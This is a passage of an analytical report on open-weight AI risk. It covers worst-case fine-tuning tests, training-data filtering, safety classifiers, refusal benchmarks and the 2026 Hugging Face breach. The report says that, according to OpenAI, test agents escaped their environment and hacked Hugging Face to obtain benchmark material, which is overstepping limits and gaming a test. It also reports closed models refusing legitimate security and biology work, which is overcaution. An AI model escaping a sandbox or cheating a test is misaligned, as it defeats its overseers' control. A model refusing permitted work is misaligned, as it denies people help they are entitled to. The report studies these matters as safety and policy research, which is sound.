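Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk alongside marginal risk. OpenAI's High threshold addresses absolute risk, since it would catch a model that was dangerous but no more dangerous than its rivals. But the threshold limits the overall rise in risk only if it stays fixed and other developers follow a similar one, and several of them have no published safety framework.

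Test scores can also miss part of the marginal risk. gpt-oss-120b runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so many more people can use and fine-tune it than a model with the same scores that needs a whole server. Wallace and colleagues list ease of fine-tuning among the factors they did not measure.

### What has changed since 2025

Newer models are far more capable in cyber than those scored in 2025. None of the models OpenAI tested could break into even an easy simulated network without hints. A year later, Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack The Last Ones once in ten attempts. The results are not directly comparable because the networks were different, but the change is too large for the difference in networks to explain. A developer can no longer reassure anyone about a leading model's cyber risk by comparing it with o3.

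A later result also casts doubt on the finding that extra training barely improved hacking ability. Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 through further training alone and reported that the ExploitBench score more than doubled. Z.ai probably had more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined, and its purpose was legitimate. Still, the GLM-5.2 weights that anyone could download in June could evidently be trained to hack much better. A worst-case test before that release might have revealed this.

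The difference may come from how much training each model had already received. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised by their small gains, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively for agentic work. Models also need a certain level of general competence before practice on exploits helps, and gpt-oss kept failing at basic things like managing its time. Either explanation implies that developers have to repeat the test for each new model.

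Few developers have publicly tested their own models this way. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) applies the same logic to specialised models trained on biological data, assuming that attackers will fine-tune a published model and judging pre-release safeguards on that basis. The report on OpenAI's later gpt-oss-safeguard models, which classify text according to written policies, links to the original study (OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*).

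Outside testers have mostly examined the new models as released. No developer or outside tester appears to have published a worst-case test of GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.

### What a test of GLM-5.2 would need

GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion parameters for each token and gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion, so the same fine-tuning would take roughly eight times as much computing on GLM-5.2. Fine-tuning also needs much more memory than running the model. A common rule of thumb for full training is 16 bytes per parameter, or about 12,000 gigabytes for GLM-5.2, which would require at least 86 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Renting 128 of them for two weeks would cost about $130,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. OpenAI has not said how much computing its own test used, so it is uncertain how much a similar test would need, but a company that can train GLM-5.2 can afford a test of this size.

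Running the tests afterwards is cheap by comparison. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so 30 attempts on each of five networks would cost about $6,900.

The specialists would be harder to get. OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs set the expert benchmark for ProtocolQA and another 12 for TroubleshootingBench. A new test would also need harder cyber tasks, such as building exploits and carrying out long network attacks, preferably against active defenders. GLM-5.2 already solves most of the competition exercises in Cybench, which leaves little room to measure an improvement. To judge marginal risk fairly, the testers should also fine-tune at least one rival model.

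They would also have to keep the altered GLM-5.2 secure, because it could be more dangerous than any model the public can download. Anyone who stole its weights would get the benefit of the training without having to do it.

Time may be the biggest obstacle to testing altered models. METR's reviewers could request only changes that could be made within 14 business days, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by only about ten. Casper and colleagues consider these tests necessary for judging the risks of open weights, but a developer has no time to run them after announcing a release date. OpenAI started testing on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, which gave it time to act on the results.

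A developer also needs a plan in case the altered model reaches High. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach that level if progress continued at a similar pace. They wrote that safe releases would then probably require new approaches, including ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

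## Filtered training data: safeguards meant to survive modification

Anyone who downloads a model can strip out its refusals. Instead of relying on them, a developer could keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing the relevant documents from the training data before the main training run. Anyone who wanted the model to have that knowledge would have to teach it, which should take much more data and effort than undoing refusals.

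In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biology. The researchers, from AISI, the University of Oxford and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, trained several models from scratch, one on ordinary text and the others on filtered text. They then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been filtered out.

### How the filter chose documents

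A language model picked 6,178 technical terms out of about 15,000 scientific papers on the subjects to be filtered out. The filter searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents in the main run contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data. A small classifier could then estimate whether each remaining document was really about the target subjects.

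The keyword search takes little compute but is crude, since its list included ordinary terms such as "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells". On test documents with known labels, it flagged 98% of the documents it was meant to catch. But in the more varied of two test sets, over half of the documents it flagged were about other topics.

The researchers therefore tried several levels of strictness. Their strict filter skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document. This removed 8.4% of the documents from the main training run and 9.4% from a shorter final stage that used higher-quality text. A looser version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 5.0% there. Even when the classifier checked flagged documents in both stages, filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

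Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GLM-5.2, and trained on 550 billion tokens.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The test had a serious flaw, because always choosing the longest answer would score 46%. They removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone, which left 868.

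They also used a harder version with 1,076 questions, without showing the model the four options together. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer and counted the most probable one as its choice. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

| Test (percent correct) | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, options shown together | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
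| Weapons-related biology, options scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General-knowledge exam | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The strictly filtered model did no better than guessing when the answer options were scored separately. When the options were shown together, the filtered models kept slightly more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, though some of what they kept may be skill at spotting plausible answers. Extra practice with multiple-choice tests raised the scores of the unfiltered model and a filtered one by about two points each, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the drop.

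General ability hardly changed. The looser filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it doesn't show that filtering improves a model. These tests also don't measure how much less useful a filtered model would be for vaccine research, and the researchers warn that removing so much text could affect the model in ways that standard tests miss.

### What the tenfold claim counts

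In each step of fine-tuning, the model processes a batch of examples and the training software slightly adjusts the weights. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models showed substantial resistance through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects. The test ended there, so it doesn't show how much more training would fully restore the knowledge.

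The claim of more than tenfold resistance comes from a comparison with earlier defences, which other researchers had consistently undone within several hundred steps or fewer. If an earlier defence lasted 500 steps, 10,000 steps would be 20 times as many. The claim is based on steps and tokens, which are only loosely related to the money, time and skill an attacker would need.

The difference in cost is small. Each fine-tuning run took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The researchers acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

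They think good training material may be harder to get. The public test and its accompanying collections of papers, which cover biology and other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to create. From this they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. This estimate is rough because the $200,000 also paid for writing the questions, and nobody has measured how good the material would have to be.

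O'Brien and colleagues also ran their own comparison with a leading earlier defence, circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that harmful subjects disrupt its internal processing. They applied it to their unfiltered model. Against ordinary questions, it worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better when the prompt included all the answer options. But it held up much less well under fine-tuning.

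Circuit breaking also failed quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopedia text, while the filtered models' biology scores stayed the same. This may be the most useful result for honest businesses, which can weaken a model's refusals by accident when they adapt it. A hospital that fine-tuned a filtered model on its own records would be unlikely to restore the knowledge that filtering removed.

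### Reconciling two estimates for other defences

Two estimates of how long post-training defences last seem to disagree. Bengio and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Casper and colleagues write that the best defences last for several hundred steps.

Each training step processes one batch, which can hold one example or more than a hundred, and the same examples can be used many times. If an attacker trains on 80 examples in batches of eight, one pass takes ten steps and 30 passes take 300. A defence that fails at that point could be described as failing after 80 examples or after 300 steps. The number of examples indicates how much material an attacker has to collect, while the number of steps, together with the batch size, indicates how much computing they need.

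The estimates also describe different methods. Bengio and colleagues discussed unlearning in general and relied on studies from 2024 and early 2025. Casper and colleagues agree that a few dozen steps can undo typical methods. Their figure of "several hundred" steps is for the best independently tested method.

That last condition matters because developers of defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples, and outside testers then break them with far fewer. The 10,000-step result in *Deep Ignorance* also comes from the developers themselves. The models are public, so others can check it, but until someone does, the tenfold figure compares a defence that outsiders haven't tested with defences they have already attacked. Stephen Casper helped lead *Deep Ignorance* and also worked on both of the publications behind these estimates, so the favourable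 remarks about filtering in those publications aren't independent support.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. Some slowed relearning, but none prevented it.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a more promising result, but from a much smaller test. After relearning with 60 examples, a standard method's unlearning score fell from 0.74 to 0.37, while a version with an added defence still scored 0.64. O'Brien and colleagues used about 80,000 examples against their filtered models, and the added defence might fail with far fewer than that.

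A more promising approach is to suppress the unwanted knowledge during the main training run. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Their 1-billion-parameter model then needed more than 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text as a model trained only with filtering to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical articles. This figure can't be multiplied by the tenfold figure to estimate total resistance, because predicting medical articles is a different test from answering questions about weapons-related biology. Stronger suppression also worsened performance on the text the developer wanted to keep, though this trade-off improved as the models grew.

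### Larger models and commercial releases

The small size of these models is a serious limitation. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model scored about 50% on the full biology test, and they gave it no chat training. The largest Llama model in FAR.AI's safety-gap study scored about 85% on weapons-related biology questions, so filtering would have to keep far more knowledge out of a model like that.

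Filtering could become more or less effective as models get larger. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied a filter that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. In their models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more as the models got larger. If this trend continued, filtering would work best on the models that need it most. However, Casper and colleagues point out that larger models may learn more from each document, so the few documents that the filter misses could matter more. A capable model might also infer some of the missing knowledge from harmless text. GLM-5.2 is about 400 times the size of the largest model Rathi and Radford tested, so the trend they found may not hold at that size.

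According to O'Brien and colleagues, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering their training data to some extent by August 2025, but no developer had explained exactly what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering in gpt-oss was ineffective. This fits OpenAI's worst-case test, in which the model answered most of the long-form questions on biological threats once its refusals were gone. OpenAI may have filtered too little text or the wrong text, so the result doesn't show that a stricter filter would fail in a model of that size.

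The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left certain viral genomes out of its training data. Researchers later showed that fine-tuning could improve some of its dual-use abilities. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without filtering, so nobody can tell how much protection the filter provided. The study therefore measures how much computing it takes to recover the lost ability in protein models of several sizes, trained on data with different levels of filtering.

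Timing is a practical obstacle to filtering. A developer has to choose the filter before its most expensive training run and may discover a mistake only at the end. It also can't filter the data for a model it has already trained. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so by the time it noticed the jump in cyber capability, filtering would have meant training a new base model.

A developer that filters its training data could still serve people who need the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training. They argue that a developer could therefore add dual-use material back fairly efficiently, and it could offer that version only to trusted users. They expect the same retraining to be quite expensive for an adversary.

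How expensive it is to undo filtering depends on the attacker. The 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* were about 0.06% of what the model had originally trained on, so an attacker could use 100 times as much text and still do far less training than the developer did. The skilled group in OpenAI's worst-case test, with millions of dollars for computing, could afford that for a small model. Filtering is therefore much better protection against someone with a rented machine and a weekend than against a government.

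*Position* (2026), which argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, also raises a political objection, noting that the same filters can suppress any information that somebody considers unwanted. A government could order developers to remove mentions of a massacre or a protest movement from the training data. Users would then find the censorship hard to reverse, because of the same durability that makes filtering attractive for removing weapons information. Developers could reduce this concern by publishing what their filters target. They have a good reason not to publish the removed documents themselves, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs as a precaution.

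### What happens when the model can look things up

A model that has lost facts through data filtering can still use them when they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 more biology questions with the help of a language model and asked each one with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage.

This is a bigger problem for current models than for those in the study, because people now routinely connect models to search tools, and anyone who self-hosts a model decides which tools it gets. Circuit breaking helped, since models with it had trouble using the passage, and it worked well combined with filtering. But no combination of defences withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied information.

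People who can search for simple facts don't need a model to find them, but a model may still save a novice a lot of work by choosing good sources and explaining them. In partial defence of filtering, Casper and colleagues suggest that models, like human experts, may search better in fields they already know. If so, a filtered model would be a worse research assistant even with full internet access. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

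Search also can't supply knowledge that nobody has written down. In OpenAI's tests, the altered gpt-oss could search the web but still did much worse than experts at working out why laboratory procedures had failed.

### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge comes from a small set of documents that the model can do without. O'Brien and colleagues think this explains why their filtering worked, because precise scientific facts appear in only a small share of the training text. A model can't deduce how a particular virus behaves from general principles, because that knowledge comes from laboratory work. Most customers will never ask about it, so the developer loses little business by leaving it out.

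Hacking overlaps much more with ordinary work. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it handles unexpected input and write a program that takes advantage of the mistake. Repairing the flaw takes most of the same skills. A developer could remove hacking tutorials and published exploits, but the model would still learn many of these skills from ordinary code. Removing that code as well would ruin the model as a programming tool, which many customers pay for. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security.

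Models can also learn to hack by practising, without documents on the subject, because they can see immediately whether an attack crashes a program. GLM-5.3's gains in exploit building came entirely from training after the main run, which a filter on the original documents would not have affected. In biology, by contrast, checking an idea usually takes a laboratory and a lot of time.

When Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, the model's score on the company's own hacking test fell by less than ten points. In *Deep Ignorance*, the strict filter reduced one of the biology scores to the level of guessing. The tests are too different to compare exactly, but the gap is roughly what one would expect, because hacking knowledge overlaps with programming.

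Filtering also does little to prevent behaviour that requires no special knowledge, such as writing abusive text. Earlier researchers had removed toxic and harmful text from the training data of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. When O'Brien and colleagues tested that model, it was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than an unfiltered one, and some prompts were better at getting harmful output from it, possibly because a model must see harmful behaviour to recognise and avoid it. A developer would therefore still need refusal training alongside a filter.

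### Add-on classifiers

A company that deploys an open-weight model can also add a safeguard outside the model. In August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, an open-weight classifier with 3 billion parameters that screens text and images. Mistral says in *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) that the classifier matches models up to seven times its size on text safety. A small business could afford to run it, since Mistral says it runs on one graphics chip with 16 gigabytes of memory.

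Many older classifiers check for a fixed list of categories, but Shieldstral lets the deployer write its own policy as a plain-language question, such as whether a message promotes violence against a protected group. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* explains that the classifier returns a single score and the deployer can choose the threshold for blocking. A school might set a low threshold for its homework assistant and accept some false alarms. A security company could allow questions about malware that the school would block, and neither would have to retrain the classifier.

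How much this helps depends on the requests. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a different classifier, built for biology. It missed only seven harmful requests in the main test, but its detection rate dropped to 92.0% when the requests looked like legitimate research. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of getting through, ten attempts would give a 57% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.92^10). On a hosted service, the deployer can close an account after the first few blocked requests, which makes an imperfect classifier much more useful.

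Technical hacking tasks would probably be harder to screen. When exploit work looks like ordinary debugging, a classifier that reads the same messages has no more information about the user's intentions than the model does. The classifier might still help if the deployer forbids all exploit building, which would be reasonable for a school but not for a security company.

The Shieldstral classifier protects only the services that run it. According to Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, the company offers no API for it, so each deployer has to install the classifier and connect it to its own model. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it can skip that step. A developer could require a classifier in its licence, but many services that run uncensored models already ignore the models' licences.

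## Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and the case for open weights

Filters on closed models can block defenders as well as attackers. They blocked Hugging Face's security team in July 2026, and advocates of open weights have cited the case since.

According to OpenAI (2026), agents it was testing on the ExploitGym benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to get material that would help them pass the test. The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13, and the agents reached five datasets that seem to relate to such benchmarks.

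### What Hugging Face asked the models to do

The security team had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face's first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), describes how the company used AI to reconstruct the timeline, collect technical traces of the attack, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

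To do this, a model has to read the attacker's commands and code. Hugging Face first sent them to leading closed models through commercial APIs, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The company complained that these guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which kept the attack data and the credentials in it inside the company.

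Hugging Face did not name the closed models until a longer report on July 27. They were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The wording suggests they did some of it. Without a count of requests and refusals, nobody can compare the episode with the refusal rates evaluators have measured. Other closed models might have refused less, as GPT-5.5 did in SaferAI's tests.

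GLM-5.2, which had refused none of CAISI's exploit-building tasks, did not refuse the work. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the team used a compressed version of the model to decode the intruder's disguised traffic and to build a tool for browsing the intruder's activity. After decoding, the team found four times as many secrets, such as passwords and keys, as a plain search of the logs had turned up.

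### Whether GLM-5.2 changed the outcome

Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with helping to decipher the agents' messages, according to the company summary reproduced in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The company retrieved some of the logs for that work while it was already stopping the intrusion. Its detection system, which uses language models the company doesn't name, had raised the alarm, and the attack ended after the security team cut the intruder's network access. Some press coverage went further and credited GLM-5.2 with defeating the attack. One version of the headline for Udinmwen (2026), *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, described the model as "containing" the rogue agent.

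OpenAI says Hugging Face had begun "containment and forensic reconstruction" with open-source models before the two companies made contact. That could mean a model helped with the containment too, but Hugging Face itself describes using models only for analysis.

The analysis still mattered because an intruder who keeps a working key can come back, so it helps to learn quickly which keys to cancel. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The company also replaced many credentials as a precaution, which would have limited the damage from a slower investigation.

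GLM-5.2 therefore probably shortened the investigation a lot but didn't stop the attack. It is unclear whether the team needed this particular model, since DeepSeek V4-Pro was also available for download and Hugging Face has not reported trying it. The case is better evidence for having some capable open-weight model at hand than for releasing GLM-5.2 specifically.

### What the refusals cost

Hugging Face could get around the refusals because it had the staff and hardware to run a very large model. At about four bits per parameter, GLM-5.2's weights take up around 375 gigabytes and fit on four H200 chips. Renting the chips at an assumed $3 per chip-hour would cost about $290 a day. Many companies could afford that, but few could set up the model in the middle of an emergency. Hugging Face sensibly advises defenders to choose and test a model beforehand.

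Refusals can also do harm outside emergencies. In The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, a software team describes asking Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for a security review of its own open-source project. One stopped early, and the other tried to hand the job to a less capable model. This is a single anecdote, but a developer who gives up at that point may publish software with flaws the review would have caught.

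*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a column on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that a closed model carried out the attack, other closed models failed to help the victim, and an open one did help. But OpenAI had reduced the attacking models' refusals for the test and was running them without its usual classifiers, so the attack isn't evidence that the safeguards on public closed models fail to stop attackers. It shows what a very capable model can do without safeguards, and anyone can run a downloaded model without them.

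*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, as seeing "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". The problem with this argument, as with judging a release only by its marginal risk, is that it lets the least cautious developer set the standard for everyone. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

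Verified access is a less drastic remedy. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme after the attack, and a company that already had such access might not have needed GLM-5.2. But it would have had to pass vetting in advance and send attack data and live credentials to an outside company. In this case, that company was OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack.

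### Refusals in biology: BioSecBench-Refusal

The Hugging Face case can't show how often safeguards stop legitimate work or whether they stop the right people. In August 2026 LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, published a benchmark that addresses both questions for biology. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes 107 tasks written by 14 specialists. Of these, 61 are routine tasks in which the model carries out a legitimate analysis adapted from published research. The other 46 are fictional projects that look like ordinary research but conceal a biological threat.

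LatchBio tested 16 pairings of a model with the software that lets it use tools. Its refusal rates combine the model's own refusals with blocks by the provider's filter:

| | Routine tasks | Concealed threats |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest refusal rate | 7% | 1% |
| Highest refusal rate | 74% | 62% |
| Share not refused, across the 16 pairings | 26% to 93% | 38% to 99% |

The strictest pairing still let through more than a third of the concealed threats. Nearly every pairing refused routine tasks more often than threats. This gap widened as the tasks required stricter laboratory containment, up to the second-highest of the four standard levels, so legitimate researchers studying dangerous organisms had the most trouble.

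Most of the refusals came from filters. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. If the model had declined the blocked tasks at the same rate as the rest, it would have refused about 7% of all the routine tasks without its filter (4 ÷ 60). Many of a closed model's refusals can therefore disappear when someone runs the weights without the filter.

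The pairings that refused more routine tasks also refused more threats (r = 0.91), so differences in general strictness account for about 83% of the variation in threat refusals. LatchBio concludes that the safeguards react to the wording of a request rather than the underlying biology. That is plausible, but any general caution would produce the same correlation. Some pairings also share a model or a provider's filter, so the benchmark contains fewer than 16 independent results.

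The choice of tasks probably exaggerates the problem. The routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen", while the specialists wrote the threats to avoid obvious warning signs. A keyword filter would do badly on this benchmark even if it caught most openly dangerous requests. The test would be fairer if both groups of tasks used similar vocabulary. With only 46 tasks, a refusal rate near one half also has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A task that a model didn't refuse may still have been beyond its abilities, so the share not refused overstates how often an attacker would get real help.

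LatchBio also asked the models to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the threats, up from 13%. LatchBio tentatively takes this as a sign that reasoning helps, but the improvement was three tasks at most. GPT-5.5's refusals of routine tasks also rose, from 4% to 20% in one pairing, so it may just have become more likely to refuse any task.

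### Why refusing more isn't always safer

Suppose one request in a thousand conceals a threat, and a service refuses 74% of routine requests and 62% of threats. These are the highest rates in LatchBio's results, and they may well come from the same pairing, since Claude Opus models were strictest on both groups. Out of 100,000 requests, the results would be:

| | Routine requests | Concealed threats |
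|---|---|---|
| Refused | 73,926 | 62 |
| Accepted | 25,974 | 38 |

The service stops 62 threats, which is a benefit, but it turns away about 1,200 honest requests for each one. Refusing 74% of all requests at random would have stopped more threats while turning away nearly the same number of honest requests. Threats also make up a larger share of the accepted requests (0.15%) than of all requests (0.1%). A service uses refusals well only if it refuses harmful requests much more often than legitimate ones.

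Refusals protect even less against attackers who keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 62% chance of refusal, someone who tried five times would get through at least once in 91% of cases (1 − 0.62^5), unless the provider closed the account first. An honest researcher who is refused may instead give up or switch to a model that doesn't refuse. If that model runs on a private machine, the original provider can no longer see signs of misuse.

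A low refusal rate can be just as uninformative, so evaluators should report refusals of harmful and legitimate tasks together, as LatchBio does.

### The companies' case for open weights

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. CBS News reports that the signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that a ban was the wrong response. Their arguments deserve an answer even though some signatories would profit from wider use of open-weight models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Google rent out computing power.

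The companies' first argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. The Hugging Face case supports this, especially for work that involves confidential data or material that looks malicious. But the team needed help understanding an attack, not carrying one out, so the case is weaker evidence for publishing a model that can build complete exploits.

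The companies also argue that open weights increase transparency and help people find and fix vulnerabilities. Tests by CAISI, Irregular and Anthropic show that outside scrutiny has worked for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Fixing what testers find is harder, because nobody can make users install a corrected version.

A third argument for open weights is that they increase competition and make customers less dependent on a single supplier. Open-weight models tend to cost less, and several companies can host the same one, so a customer who dislikes one supplier's prices can switch to another. Customers can also lose a closed model without warning, as when the US government suspended Claude Fable 5 in June. A business that had downloaded GLM-5.2 could have kept using it, but would still depend on Z.ai for any successor.

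Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, extends this argument to countries that can't train their own leading models. He cites research finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that 30 of those countries have regions with AI chips. For other countries, downloading a model and adapting it locally may be the only alternative to sending sensitive data abroad. But a government without data-centre chips can't run GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and would need a much smaller model, which is usually less dangerous. Independence is therefore a strong reason to keep publishing small models, but a weaker reason to publish the most capable ones.

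### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the letter's claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards. "It seems at least as likely to me that ..." he wrote in a blog post.

Open weights have clearly helped researchers study protections inside the model. FAR.AI could measure the safety gap only because it could alter Llama and Qwen models, and outsiders can attack the *Deep Ignorance* models, which were trained on filtered data, because the researchers published them. But a company that hosts its own model has the advantage in using filters and monitoring. Anthropic, for example, caught people misusing Claude this way.

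Amodei's doubt is therefore reasonable for system-level safeguards and less convincing for refusal training and data filtering. Researchers could get some of the same benefit from controlled access to a closed model's weights, but the developer would decide who can look for its mistakes. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this dispute. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's main stated worry about open weights has shifted from intellectual property theft to safety.

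### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that defenders gain more than attackers. He says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions of others. He also told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers the claim about millions of attacks overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which a hospital can't do.

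Delangue's business depends on open models, but he is right that defences can spread. Once somebody fixes a flaw in a widely used program, every user can install the fix. Attacks can spread too, since an exploit that works on one unpatched server will often work on thousands. Whether defenders or attackers benefit more depends on whether fixes reach vulnerable organisations before attackers do, and Papadatos's hospital is a realistic example of an organisation that updates slowly. Hugging Face is much better equipped than most victims because it has its own AI specialists and security team.

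Defenders and attackers both took an interest in GLM-5.2 within days of its release. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry called it the first open-weight model it would recommend for cybersecurity work close to the standard of the best closed models. A consultant at GuidePoint Security, another firm, said hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get the model to help them, though such discussion doesn't prove that any attacks succeeded. In August Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This doesn't establish that the attack used an open-weight model, because open-source agents can also run on closed models.

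Privacy may benefit attackers more than defenders. The security blogger joshuasaxe181906 argues that hackers who used closed models risked exposing their methods and targets, because the provider kept records. GLM-5.2 removed that risk. Hugging Face also valued this privacy, but defenders, unlike criminals, can sometimes get it through a contract with a provider they trust.

The balance also depends on the model. GLM-5.2's main weakness was carrying out long attacks, which is harder than reading logs, so defenders could get much of its value while attackers still struggled. Delangue's argument is quite persuasive for a model like that. It is less persuasive for GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits, because attackers gain a new ability while hospitals still take just as long to install updates.

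### Two further replies

Advocates of open weights also point out that closed models' safeguards fail. FAR.AI found hundreds of ways past the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the developer of a hosted model can patch such flaws for all its users.

Another reply is that restricting releases in one country would leave people free to download models from elsewhere. *Chinese oepn-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, cites Hugging Face figures that give Chinese models 41% of downloads over the past year. Download counts don't measure how dangerous a model is, but by CAISI's assessments, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were each probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at release. Attackers would therefore lose little cyber capability if the US stopped its own companies from publishing weights. The reply is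 much weaker against Chinese restrictions, which would cut attackers off from the strongest new models.

Gomes adds that restrictions can push people towards unsupervised channels unless they have a legitimate alternative. His evidence is indirect because it mostly concerns smuggled chips and employees who use AI tools their companies have banned. Still, weights are easier to smuggle than chips. But a restriction could at least delay access to more capable successors. Governments acting together would get a longer delay than one acting alone, though none will act if each waits for the others.

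A ban on using foreign weights would work worse than a limit on publishing new ones. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes that an American model attacked an American company, which then got help from a Chinese model. A US ban on Chinese models would have denied Hugging Face that help, but a criminal with a copy of GLM-5.2 could have ignored the ban.
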